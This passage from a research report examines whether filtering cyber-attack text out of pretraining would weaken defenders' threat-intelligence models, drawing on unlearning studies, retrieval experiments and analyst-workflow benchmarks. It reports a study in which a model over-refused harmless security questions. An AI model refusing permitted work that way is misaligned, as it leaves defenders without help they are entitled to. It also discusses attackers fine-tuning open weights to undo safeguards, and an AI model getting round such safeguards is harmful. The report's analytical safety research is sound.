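The gradient is the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest. Normal training subtracts it to make the next token easier to predict, so adding it makes that token harder to predict.

The developer still has to decide which text is unwanted, and for intrusion reports this decision could matter more than it does with a filter. Filtering only keeps the model from training on such reports, whereas training a model to predict them badly might also make it worse at reading one that an analyst supplies.

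### Separating attack instructions from security knowledge

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers one way to draw the line. It sorts sentences from a collection of hazardous cyber text into "practical" ones, about hands-on, low-level attack operations, and "non-practical" ones, which are conceptual or defensive. The three kinds of document from the freight case would fare differently under that rule:

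| Document | Practical sentences | Other sentences | Likely result if a filter judges whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-611 page | Few, perhaps an example of flawed code | What the mistake is and how to avoid it | Kept |
| ATT&CK page for T1003.001 | Tools and commands for copying passwords from memory | How to detect and prevent this | Uncertain |
| Intrusion report on DockView | How the intruders got in and what they ran | Victims, dates, likely culprits, advice | Probably removed if it includes the commands |

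These are guesses about a rule designed for another purpose. If the guesses are right, the filter would remove the text a model would learn attribution from and keep the text it would learn weakness mapping from.

*Mark, Don't Erase* also gives a reason to expect more collateral damage in cyber than in biology. Its method teaches an already trained model to mark hazardous knowledge with a special token instead of erasing it. The biology version needed only general Wikipedia text to preserve the model's other abilities. For the cyber version, the researchers added 2,979 harmless security questions, about a fifth of the 14,068 training examples. They explain that harmless security knowledge lies closer to the hazardous material and the model otherwise tended to refuse too much.

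That evidence comes from fine-tuning a finished model, so it may not apply to pretraining. But it suggests that a cyber filter would have larger side effects than the minor ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

### How much text a cyber filter would touch

Two of the teams that added cyber text to models searched for it in FineWeb, which has about 15 trillion tokens. The amounts they collected give a rough idea of how much a filter might remove. Yu and colleagues ended up with 2.57 billion tokens, or 0.02% of FineWeb. Suryanto and colleagues had 46.8 billion, or 0.3%, after removing near-duplicates, but that figure includes some general educational text they had mixed in.

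Apart from that mixing, much of the eighteen-fold difference probably comes from where each classifier drew the line. The teams had trained different classifiers on different examples. On a collection this large, small differences in strictness matter a great deal. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 0.3% of ordinary text would add

*0.003 × 15 trillion = 45 billion tokens*

which is almost as much as the larger count. The two classifiers could agree on every intrusion report and still produce totals this far apart.

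Neither count predicts what a real filter would remove. The teams were collecting useful security text, so they would have kept advice on passwords and news about data leaks, which a filter for attack instructions should leave in. A developer's filter would also cover code, where many working exploits are published, whereas FineWeb consists of web pages.

Even the larger count is tiny beside the 8.42% of documents that the biology filter removed. But a cyber filter that removes little text could still remove important knowledge, because intrusion reports take up very little space. The 3,506 security reports that Ovadia and colleagues used average about 2,400 tokens each. If the web held 100,000 such reports, an invented number, they would total 240 million tokens, or 0.0016% of FineWeb. A developer could delete all of them without noticeably shrinking the corpus or lowering any general score,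 but the model would lose most of the detailed accounts of how particular groups work.

### Unlearning as a cheap substitute

Unlearning, which is meant to suppress knowledge in a finished model, takes much less compute than training two models from scratch, and researchers have often tested it on WMDP's cyber questions. Li and colleagues presented an unlearning method when they introduced WMDP in 2024. In their tests, it largely preserved knowledge of general biology and computer science, but it removed introductory knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, virology and computer security, along with the hazardous knowledge.

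Later studies don't always test them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. On Zephyr-7B, an older open model, the method lowered the WMDP cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The small drop in MMLU doesn't rule out a complete loss on its computer security questions, which would account for only about 0.3 of the 0.85 points.

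The hazard test also contains harmless questions. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people checked 128 of WMDP's cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer these as well as before. The researchers' model started at 58%, so the lowest score they would expect from a perfectly precise method is

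*(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 = 30%*

Zephyr-7B started at 43.10%, so the same calculation gives 27.8%. Its score after unlearning was slightly lower. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the method had also suppressed some ordinary knowledge of Linux. A developer who kept tightening a cyber filter until the WMDP score reached 25% would remove knowledge that every system administrator needs.

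Unlearning is a poor substitute for filtering. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody can currently certify that an unlearning method has removed knowledge rather than hidden it. These methods have consistently done badly when tested by determined attackers. An unlearned model was trained on the intrusion reports and may still draw on them in ways a filtered model can't. Unlearning may also have damaged the model in ways that filtering would avoid. Its score on an attribution test could therefore be higher or lower than a filtered model's.

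### Whether defenders could train the knowledge back in

A security company that received a filtered model could try to restore the missing knowledge with its own reports, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests this would be hard. The researchers trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, as an attacker might, and the scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. They present this resistance to retraining as an advantage, but a defender with the same amount of text would face the same obstacle.

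Defenders may have far more text and time than that. Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B added about 9 and 17 times as much cyber text, respectively, to existing models. Nobody has tried this on a model that started with no cyber text, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close.

O'Brien now argues that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. Defenders can do both too, and supplying a report in the prompt requires no training.

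## How much search and supplied documents restore

Most of the scores so far come from closed-book tests, but an analyst using a filtered model could paste in a report or let the model search. The loss in practice might then be much smaller. The figure that matters to this analyst is the open-book cost:

*open-book cost = score of full-corpus model with search − score of filtered model with the same search*

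GPT-5 scores 39% on attribution in AthenaBench when it answers from memory and 63% when it can search. If filtering lowered those scores to a hypothetical 15% and 58%, the model would lose 24 points without search but only 5 with it.

### GPT-5 with web search

Alam and colleagues gave GPT-5 web search on three of AthenaBench's six tasks.

| Task | Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
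| Attribution (accuracy) | 100 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Mitigations (F1) | 500 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
| Techniques (accuracy) | 500 | 76.0 | 79.6 |

The weakness and severity tasks were considered unsuitable because their questions reuse descriptions from the public vulnerability database, so a search could presumably find the official answer directly.

With search, GPT-5 answered only 18 more technique questions correctly, which could be chance. It could already give most of the technique numbers without search, so there was little room for improvement. A model whose training data had been filtered to remove the catalogue might gain far more.

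In one mitigation question, an attacker with brief access to an office connects a TinyPilot to a PC. This small device sits between the PC and its keyboard and mouse, and lets someone control the PC over a network. Without search, GPT-5 answered M1030, Network Segmentation, explaining that a divided network would keep the attacker from reaching the device. With search, it correctly answered M1034, Limit Hardware Installation, and cited ATT&CK's page on the technique.

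GPT-5's first answer was a sensible defence, but not the one MITRE lists. Alam and colleagues took the correct answers from ATT&CK, so the page GPT-5 found by searching was in effect the answer key. An analyst who wanted MITRE's advice would open the same page, so search is a fair replacement for memory on this task.

The attribution gain is harder to interpret. The published APT41 question includes the malware names and exact subdomains the attackers used. Searching for any of these could turn up the report behind the question, which names the group. If a published report already names the attackers, an analyst doesn't need a model to identify them. An analyst investigating a new break-in rarely has such a report to find, since the malware may have no name and the domains may appear nowhere else.

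GPT-5 may have compared the facts in the question with older reports on each group's habits, as an analyst would, or it may have found the published answer. A filtered model could probably look up a published answer about as well as any other model, so filtering could lower open-book scores on this test only slightly even if it made the model much worse on new attacks.

### Retrieval from a fixed library

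For CTIConnect, Cheng and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed library of 321 security reports and four catalogues: CVE, CWE, ATT&CK and CAPEC (a MITRE list of common attack patterns). The benchmark has 1,860 questions in nine tasks. They tested ten models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5, on 691 of the questions. When they reran three models on the full set, scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points and the ranking stayed the same.

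In ordinary retrieval, software converts the question and every passage in the library into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model the closest matches, typically five. The researchers also designed three tailored methods:

- For questions that link two catalogues, the model first rewrites the description in the catalogue's own vocabulary. "Enumerate usernames by observing differences in response timing" becomes "observable discrepancy", which is close to the title of CWE-203.
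- For passages from reports, the model splits the text into single behaviours, rewrites each one and searches for them separately.
- For questions that span several reports, software finds reports that mention the same groups, malware or vulnerabilities. It uses a dictionary of aliases, so a search for APT29 also finds reports on Cozy Bear.

The table gives average scores for the ten models, in per cent.

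| Task | Questions in full set | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness | 290 | 10 | 67 | 97 |
| Weakness to an example vulnerability | 308 | 2 | 61 | 94 |
| Attack pattern to ATT&CK technique | 261 | 6 | 69 | 98 |
| Weakness to attack pattern | 280 | 0 | 64 | 97 |
| Campaign history from several reports | 111 | – | 57 | 63 |
| Attacker profile from several reports | 135 | – | 52 | 64 |
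| Malware family history from several reports | 95 | – | 35 | 39 |
| Techniques in a report passage | 160 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Weaknesses in a report passage | 220 | 44 | 54 | 57 |

Retrieval helped most on the four tasks that link catalogues, where closed-book scores were surprisingly low. GPT-5 got 15% on the first of these tasks, against 72% on AthenaBench's weakness questions. The wording of the questions may explain the low scores. *CTIArena* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of CTIConnect, includes a sample question that asks for the root cause of CVE-2025-52988 without describing the flaw. A model without retrieval can answer that only if it has memorised the record. CTIConnect's printed example does describe the flaw, so it is unclear how many of the newer questions give only a CVE number.

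Filtering could hardly lower closed-book scores that are already close to zero. The tailored scores suggest that a model with access to the catalogues doesn't need to remember how their entries connect.

Gains were much smaller on the tasks that use reports. The labels on the table's last two rows are probably swapped. *CTIArena* gives the same scores for these tasks, based on 50 technique questions and 120 weakness questions. GPT-5's closed-book score in the techniques row is 82.5%, which is 99 correct answers out of 120 but isn't possible with 50 questions. If the labels are swapped, ordinary retrieval raised the technique score by 10 points but did not raise the weakness score.

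None of CTIConnect's nine tasks clearly tests whether a model can identify an unknown attacker. The sample question on attacker profiles begins with the group's name. The benchmark therefore shows little about the skill that probably depends most on intrusion reports.

### Where ordinary retrieval failed

On the catalogue tasks, the right entry ranked 4.2 on average, just inside the five results usually given to the model. It ranked 6.5 for report passages and 9.2 for questions across several reports, so the model often did not receive it. The low rankings were largely due to differences in wording and group names. More complex general-purpose methods, such as reordering the results or searching in several rounds, closed only a small part of the gap to the tailored methods.

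Poor search results can also make a model less accurate than it is without search. GPT-5's score on one of the two passage tasks fell from 83% to 74% with ordinary retrieval. *CTIArena* describes a passage whose correct answer was CWE-308, Use of Single-factor Authentication. The search returned text about password policies, and some models answered with a category about passwords or login attempts.

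The tailored methods may work less well for a filtered model. In two of them, the model being tested does the rewriting, so it has to know roughly how the catalogue would describe a behaviour. A model that had never seen ATT&CK or CWE might rewrite badly and then search for the wrong thing. The alias dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it is separate from the model.

With better tools and written advice, a smaller model can outscore a larger one. *CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) let newer models search the CTIConnect library as agents, choosing each step themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 61.0% with plain text files. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.5% with written advice and tools that follow the official links between catalogues. But a small model trained on ordinary data isn't the same as a filtered one, so this is only a hint that tools could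 offset filtering.

Memory may have affected scores on one task in that study. The models had to find a vulnerability that illustrates a given weakness, and their scores with plain files ranged from 21% to 77%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the spread to how many CVE records each model remembers, since all the models searched the same files. But the models also differ in how well they search, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

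### What the splits by date show

Cheng and colleagues also compared older and newer questions on six CTIConnect tasks and found that scores typically differed by no more than 2 points. They split each task at its median date rather than at a model's training cutoff, and they don't say which model they used. The model may have trained on much of the newer material too, so the comparison can't show whether memory of older material matters.

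In the "techniques" row, scores were 5 points lower on the newer questions in all three set-ups. With only 24 older and 36 newer questions, a difference of 13 points could easily be chance. The retrieval scores also don't match the main results. Ordinary retrieval scored 97% to 100% on the first two tasks in this analysis, but no model scored above 75% on either task in the main table.

### Finding evidence or finding the answer

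Researchers could test whether search replaces memory or just finds published answers by controlling which pages it returns. For the APT41 question, they would remove the malware names and subdomains, block every page about that campaign, and leave in older reports on APT41 and other groups. They would then ask the edited question with and without search. If search still raised the score, the model would be using evidence from earlier attacks. If the gain disappeared, the original search had mostly been finding the answer. A security company's unpublished reports would make an even better test, because no page would contain the answer.

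The researchers would also have to block the benchmark itself, since half of AthenaBench's attribution questions are now public. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: search results that show the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain some of a question's context, and pages that contain the question and its answer.

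*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a related experiment on general web research. Six models first answered difficult questions without any tools, and on average got 26.1% right in at least one of four attempts. When they then searched a library from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the right answer, the average fell to 6.2%. In other runs, with the supporting documents available, more than half of the models' search queries started from something the models had come up with themselves rather than found. Models often seem to guess an answer and then search for confirmation.

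A model that had never read about APT41 couldn't make that guess. To see how models search without a guess to start from, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts less than 90 days old, some about software vulnerabilities. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the older benchmark. People who could search the web solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

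This is the best reason to expect that an unfiltered model's gain from search overstates what a filtered model would gain. The comparison is inexact because a filtered model might still know APT41's name from the news, and a famous group has many more pages written about it than an obscure recent event does.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

*Deep Ignorance* contains the only direct test in this report of how filtered models perform when given the missing information, although it concerns biology rather than cyber. The researchers took 1,000 paper abstracts from the collection of hazardous documents and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Models answered either from memory or with the abstract in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reports that both filtered and unfiltered models performed well with the abstract.

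So a model trained on little text about a subject can still find a fact in a passage about it. For a threat analyst, that would be enough to answer questions such as when the DockView intruders' program ran. But the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial to answer with the abstract in front of them, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model can judge what an unfamiliar detail means or combine evidence from ten reports.

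The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous topics disrupt its internal processing. These models did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. A developer who combined a cyber filter with circuit breaking might leave analysts with a model that couldn't use a report they pasted in.

The researchers suggest that a developer who keeps a model's weights private could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. A security company could do the same with its library of intrusion reports. They also point out that when harmful information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. Likewise, if search helps a defender's model only when someone has already published the answer, the analyst could have found it too.

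### What search may not replace

An analyst who remembers a group that targets freight companies and runs its programs at two in the morning can search for that group by name. A model without that knowledge has to search for "scheduled task" and "freight", and may get thousands of pages. If it classifies the nightly job as routine maintenance, it won't search for it.

Written instructions can supply some of this know-how. In *CTIFoundry*, GPT-5.4 scored 52% and 50% on the two passage tasks when given plain files. Adding advice on how to investigate, such as restating each behaviour in the catalogue's terms, raised those scores to 62% and 65% without any new tools. It is unclear whether advice could also replace what a model learns from thousands of attack reports.

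A simple formula shows how much depends on these skills. If *h* is the share of questions for which search finds the right evidence, then

*score = h × accuracy with the right evidence + (1 − h) × accuracy without it*

On 100 selected CTIConnect questions, the strongest models answered correctly 89% of the time when retrieval returned the right evidence. When it returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 still answered correctly 42% of the time, presumably from memory, and Llama 3 8B did so 18% of the time. The table uses these figures, with invented values of *h*, to illustrate three ways a filter might affect a model.

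| Model | *h* | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without it | Score | Open-book cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80% | 89% | 42% | 80% | – |
| Filtered, loses only memory | 80% | 89% | 18% | 75% | 5 points |
| Filtered, also searches worse | 60% | 89% | 18% | 61% | 19 points |
| Filtered, also reads worse | 60% | 61% | 18% | 44% | 36 points |

AthenaBench, CTIConnect and CTIFoundry tested ordinary released models, not versions trained with and without intrusion reports. No one has therefore measured how much filtering lowers open-book performance on threat intelligence, and any row of the table could be close to the truth. The biology result is some evidence against the last row, but only for questions as easy as the ones in that test.

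## Whether benchmark scores predict defenders' work

If a filter lowered a model's CTIBench score by 10 points, the drop would matter to a threat analyst only if the model also became worse at the analyst's job. Predictive validity is how well a score on one task predicts performance on another. Checking it requires tests that resemble the job. Several tests now have models sort incoming articles, draft reports, write detection rules and search logs for intruders. Most of their published scores are for models from spring 2026 or earlier, so today's best models would probably do better.

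### Sorting articles and drafting reports

The freight company's report on DockView reaches an analyst along with hundreds of other articles. The analyst decides whether it is worth pursuing, looks for other pages about the same break-in, and writes it up for customers. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned these three stages into a benchmark based on the daily work of a large technology company's threat intelligence division. They tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and two models they had fine-tuned on the company's own security data.

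| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: share of accepted articles that were relevant | 36% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| Triage: share of relevant articles accepted | 99% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Search: useful extra pages per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Malicious addresses, file hashes and similar: precision | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
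| ATT&CK techniques: precision | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| ATT&CK techniques: recall | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Attacker profile: accuracy out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Root cause: accuracy out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The models rarely rejected an article. The published rates imply that GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99 that the experts wanted, so an analyst would still have to discard most of them.

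The models were weakest at identifying attack techniques. GPT-4o named the right technique in 51.6% of AthenaBench's short scenarios, but its precision and recall on full articles give an F1 of 0.25. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because an article can contain many techniques and a scenario has one, but analysts work from articles. The models also made up technical details. One presented a source code commit ID as the hash of a malicious file.

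The attacker profiles are the part most relevant to filtering. When asked about WIRTE, an espionage group, a model wrote little more than that the group was linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang. The experts added that WIRTE had been active since at least 2018, mainly targeted Middle Eastern governments and financial institutions, and often got in through malicious Office documents. Those details come from years of intrusion reports, and a model that had never trained on them would have even less to write unless it could search for them.

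Another language model graded the profiles, using criteria that senior analysts helped write. After two rounds of corrections, human experts agreed with more than 95% of its judgments. But the profile scores of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria, which is very unlikely for two different models. One column may be a copying error, so the apparent benefit of fine-tuning for profiles is doubtful.

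### Turning a report into a detection rule

Once analysts understand an attack, they write rules that raise an alarm if it happens again. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing such rules with 50 tasks. The researchers, all at Microsoft, imitated real attacks on Linux machines and cloud services and recorded the logs, which also contain ordinary activity. The model works as an agent that can read 37 published reports, look up ATT&CK techniques and run queries on the logs. It must then submit a rule and a query that picks out the attack.

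The quality of the final rule and query counts for 65% of the score. The rest is for earlier steps: finding a relevant report (12.5%), naming the techniques (7.5%), choosing the right logs (10%) and running at least two successful queries (5%). Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.637 out of 1, and the best GPT-5 model scored 0.572. Across all models, scores averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks but 0.282 on cloud tasks, which all involved multi-step attacks.

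Chakraborty and colleagues also withheld the reports, along with some other threat intelligence tools, from five models on 25 of the tasks. All five scores fell, but a model without reports automatically loses the marks for finding one. The fifth column shows that loss, estimated from the published weights and differences.

| Model | With reports | Without | Total drop | Automatic part of the drop | Drop in rule quality (0 to 1) |
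|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.077 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.462 | 0.150 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.545 | 0.412 | 0.134 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.482 | 0.364 | 0.117 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Most of each drop in score is an automatic result of removing the reports. For Opus 4.6, the automatic part is larger than the total drop, because the model did better on other steps without the reports. The researchers call threat intelligence "essential" for good detection rules, but rule quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, and with 25 tasks, some of that decline could be chance.

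The effect is small partly because the task descriptions already contain much of what a report would supply. One includes an instruction to look for shell commands piped to "at", a Linux program that schedules jobs, so a model hardly needs a report for that task. The models may also have learned the reports' contents in training, since the reports were public. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent can't open a report, and a model that had never trained on any could do much worse.

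In a further experiment, GPT-5 Mini received written advice on how to build detection rules. Its score for naming techniques doubled from 0.22 to 0.44, while its score for running queries stayed at 0.12. Naming techniques, the step that most resembles an AthenaBench question, was therefore easy to improve without training.

### Finding intruders in logs

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) tested investigation, in which an analyst starts from an alert and works out what else happened. They simulated eight real attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. Each of the 589 test questions describes an alert, and the agent must query the database to find a fact connected to it, such as the identifier of a compromised account. A correct answer earns 1, but a wrong one can still earn 0.4 for including the finding one step before the answer and 0.16 for the finding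 two steps before.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. The scores seem to depend heavily on database skill. Across models, the share of successful queries correlated with the final score at 0.86. The prompt also affected scores. GPT-4o mini rose from 0.165 to 0.290 when the prompt told it to use the alert tables as a guide, passing the 0.26 that GPT-4o scored without that advice. A filter that removed intrusion reports but left programming text alone might barely change these results.

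Threat hunting is harder because there is no alarm to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had them flag the exact times of malicious events. ATT&CK groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are broad aims such as stealing credentials. To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic. In the April 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

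Opus 4.6 passed five tactics but flagged only 3.8% of all malicious events, which could happen if some tactics produce far more events than others. A model that found 10 of 1,000 events for one tactic and 8 of 10 for another would average 40.5% per tactic but find only 1.8% of the events. The security company Simbian, which developed the benchmark, also ran it on 11 models. Opus 4.6 again came first, finding an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, and no model passed. Simbian has an interest in models failing on their own, because it sells a system meant to fix this weakness, which it says reaches 95% accuracy for customers.

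Hunting probably depends more on knowledge of past attacks than investigation does, because a hunter has to know what intruders tend to do before choosing what to search for. But if the best model finds only 3.8% of events, filtering can lower its score by at most 3.8 percentage points.

Newer models have done far better on an easier test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a public training exercise that the software company Splunk released in 2017. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. With only the questions and no logs, it earned 50.0% and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. The models had probably seen answers to the exercise in training, so contamination could exaggerate the loss of ability from filtering here too.

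Scores on this exercise can also change a lot for other reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in one set of runs and 78.8% in another, after OpenAI changed the verification status of the researchers' account. The researchers couldn't tell whether that change caused the difference. A filtering experiment would have to rule out other causes of a difference this large.

### How well the rankings agree

Few models have published scores on both kinds of test. Three have scores on CTIBench's technique task, CTI-REALM and ExCyTIn-Bench. The CTIBench scores come from Yang and colleagues. SC Media reported the ExCyTIn-Bench scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which are not in Wu and colleagues' main table.

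| Model | Techniques, CTIBench (F1) | CTI-REALM | ExCyTIn-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.70 | 0.419 | 0.338 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.451 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.563 | 0.562 |

The order on CTIBench is the reverse of the order on the other two. With three models, this would happen by chance one time in six, and Yang and colleagues may have run GPT-5 at a different setting. The reversal also doesn't seem to reflect a real difference in skill, because when these models named techniques as a step in CTI-REALM, GPT-5 scored 0.55, GPT-4.1 0.29 and GPT-5 Mini 0.21.

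AthenaBench predicts results on ExCyTIn-Bench a little better. Of the three models tested on both, GPT-5 is clearly first on each, but GPT-4o leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4 points on AthenaBench and trails it by 1 on ExCyTIn-Bench. GPT-5's combined AthenaBench score is 8 points above GPT-4o's, while its ExCyTIn-Bench score is nearly double. Filtering that slightly lowers scores on short questions could therefore make a model much worse at investigations, although GPT-5's lead on ExCyTIn-Bench may partly reflect its much better tool use, which a filter wouldn't necessarily affect.

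CTI-REALM scores technique naming separately from the final rule, so the two can be compared within one test. Across its 16 model configurations, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-5.1 at medium effort was the best at naming techniques but tied for ninth on the final rule. GPT-5.2 at medium effort came second on the rule but was among the weaker configurations at naming techniques. Nine of the 16 configurations are three models at different effort settings, so this moderate correlation is based on fewer than 16 independent cases.

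The workflow tests agree better with each other. Across the nine configurations that appear on both CTI-REALM and ExCyTIn-Bench, the rank correlation is about 0.83. This agreement is less impressive given that Microsoft researchers worked on both benchmarks and both require agents to query similar logs.

A model's score on one short test doesn't always predict even its score on another. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on CTIBench and AthenaBench and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order. Tau was 0.24 for attribution and 0.29 for severity. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means the benchmarks put about 28 of the 45 pairs in the same order, when chance would give 22 or 23. The researchers mainly blame the scoring rules, such as whether a group's alias counts as correct.

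Even if scores on short tests and agentic tests correlated perfectly across released models, that wouldn't show that short tests can measure how much filtering harms defenders' work. Released models' scores mostly follow general ability. Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 cybersecurity tasks. Filtering removes particular knowledge and may leave general ability intact. If a filter removed the ATT&CK catalogue, a model's AthenaBench technique score could collapse while its CTI-REALM score hardly changed, because the agent in CTI-REALM can look techniques up. To find out whether filtering lowers scores on both kinds of test together, researchers would have to compare how much it lowers each, and nobody appears to have done that.

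### What short questions leave out

Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that analysts have to decide what matters, connect evidence from several places and explain it to someone who will act on it, and that they almost never identify an attacker by picking from multiple-choice options. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* announcement similarly contrasts analysts' work with what it calls "CTI trivia". In an example close to the DockView case, Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* says that a model can explain how attackers steal passwords from memory, and map this to ATT&CK, without being able to find it happening in a company's logs.

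Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's competence. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* that GPT-4o scored 91.25% on CyberMetric, while human experts averaged 72.24%. Yet in CyberThreat-Eval, no model's attacker profiles or reports met analysts' standards.

A high score on short questions doesn't make a model ready for the job, but such questions may still be useful for comparing models. If one model scored 90% on a quiz and 40% on the job, and another scored 80% and 30%, the quiz would overstate both models' ability by 50 points but still predict which was better and by how much.

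A stronger objection is that short questions give the model evidence that an analyst would have to find. An AthenaBench scenario about the DockView break-in would state that the intruders scheduled a nightly job, and the model would only have to supply T1053. In the logs, that job might be one line among 100,000, and most scheduled jobs are harmless. Experienced analysts notice the suspicious one partly because they have read about many intrusions. If models learn to spot such jobs the same way, a filtered model could keep its AthenaBench score and still miss this one.

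### Why filtering experiments still need short questions

Workflow tests are mostly too hard for the models that researchers can afford to train twice, once with filtered data and once without filtering. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters. On ExCyTIn-Bench, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion, scored 0.085. Wu and colleagues left out Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B because those models did about as badly. With scores this low, the measured loss in performance would be close to zero whatever the filter removed.

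Scores on short security questions have more room to fall than scores on identifying attackers from reports. Yang and colleagues' specialised model with 8 billion parameters ranks among the best on short security tests, while Llama 3 8B identified 14 of the 50 attackers in CTIBench's reports.

Attribution questions also take far fewer tokens, a few hundred to a few thousand each. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 440,000 tokens per task on CTI-REALM, or 22 million for one run through all 50 tasks. Researchers can therefore repeat an attribution question many times and average out chance differences.

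Most short questions also have a fixed answer that a program can check, while CyberThreat-Eval and part of CTI-REALM rely on a language model as judge. But the program can score answers wrongly. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, Google's Gemma 4 gave only two answers in the required format on CTIBench's 1,000 weakness questions. Both were correct, and the official scoring ignored the rest, so the model got 100%. With consistent prompts and marking, it got 70.9%. Small research models are especially likely to get the format wrong, and a filter could easily change how often they do.

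Researchers could make short questions more useful by basing them on what analysts need. The experts' additions to the WIRTE profile, which covered when the group was first active, whom it targets and how it usually gets in, would convert easily into questions. A small model could answer some of these from memory, and a program could mark the answers. Researchers would still have to test models large enough to write a full profile, to check that those that lose points on the questions also write worse profiles.

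## How a controlled comparison could measure the loss

To measure what defenders lose, a laboratory would have to train several models on different versions of one corpus and ask them all the same threat intelligence questions. No laboratory has run the experiment proposed below, although most of its parts have precedents in work on biology or general web text.

### Five versions of one corpus

| Version | What the laboratory removes | What it shows when compared with the random version |
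|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | The effect of losing text of any kind |
| Random | Ordinary text picked at random | – |
| No reports | Intrusion reports | What reports add when the model still has the catalogues |
| No catalogues | ATT&CK, CWE and the CVE records | What catalogues add when the model still has the reports |
| No cyber text | All of these, plus security manuals, tutorials and news | What cyber text of every kind adds |

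The version with text removed at random should lose as many tokens as the version without cyber text, which loses the most. Suryanto and colleagues' final web collection, about 13 million documents, gives an idea of the scale. A developer would want to add a version made with its own filter, since real filters don't sort text by source.

Reports and catalogues may contain some of the same information, since ATT&CK also has pages on attacker groups. Removing only one of these sources might therefore lower benchmark scores a little, while removing both might lower them a lot. The laboratory could separate their combined effect from that of manuals and news by training another version without reports or catalogues but with the other security text.

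Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used a similar design for models trained on protein sequences. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, and their narrowest removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In their largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss on viral proteins. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so filtering could reduce performance there the most. Most of the knowledge lost to a cyber filter might likewise concern a few heavily documented groups, so the laboratory should report attribution scores by group as well as on average.

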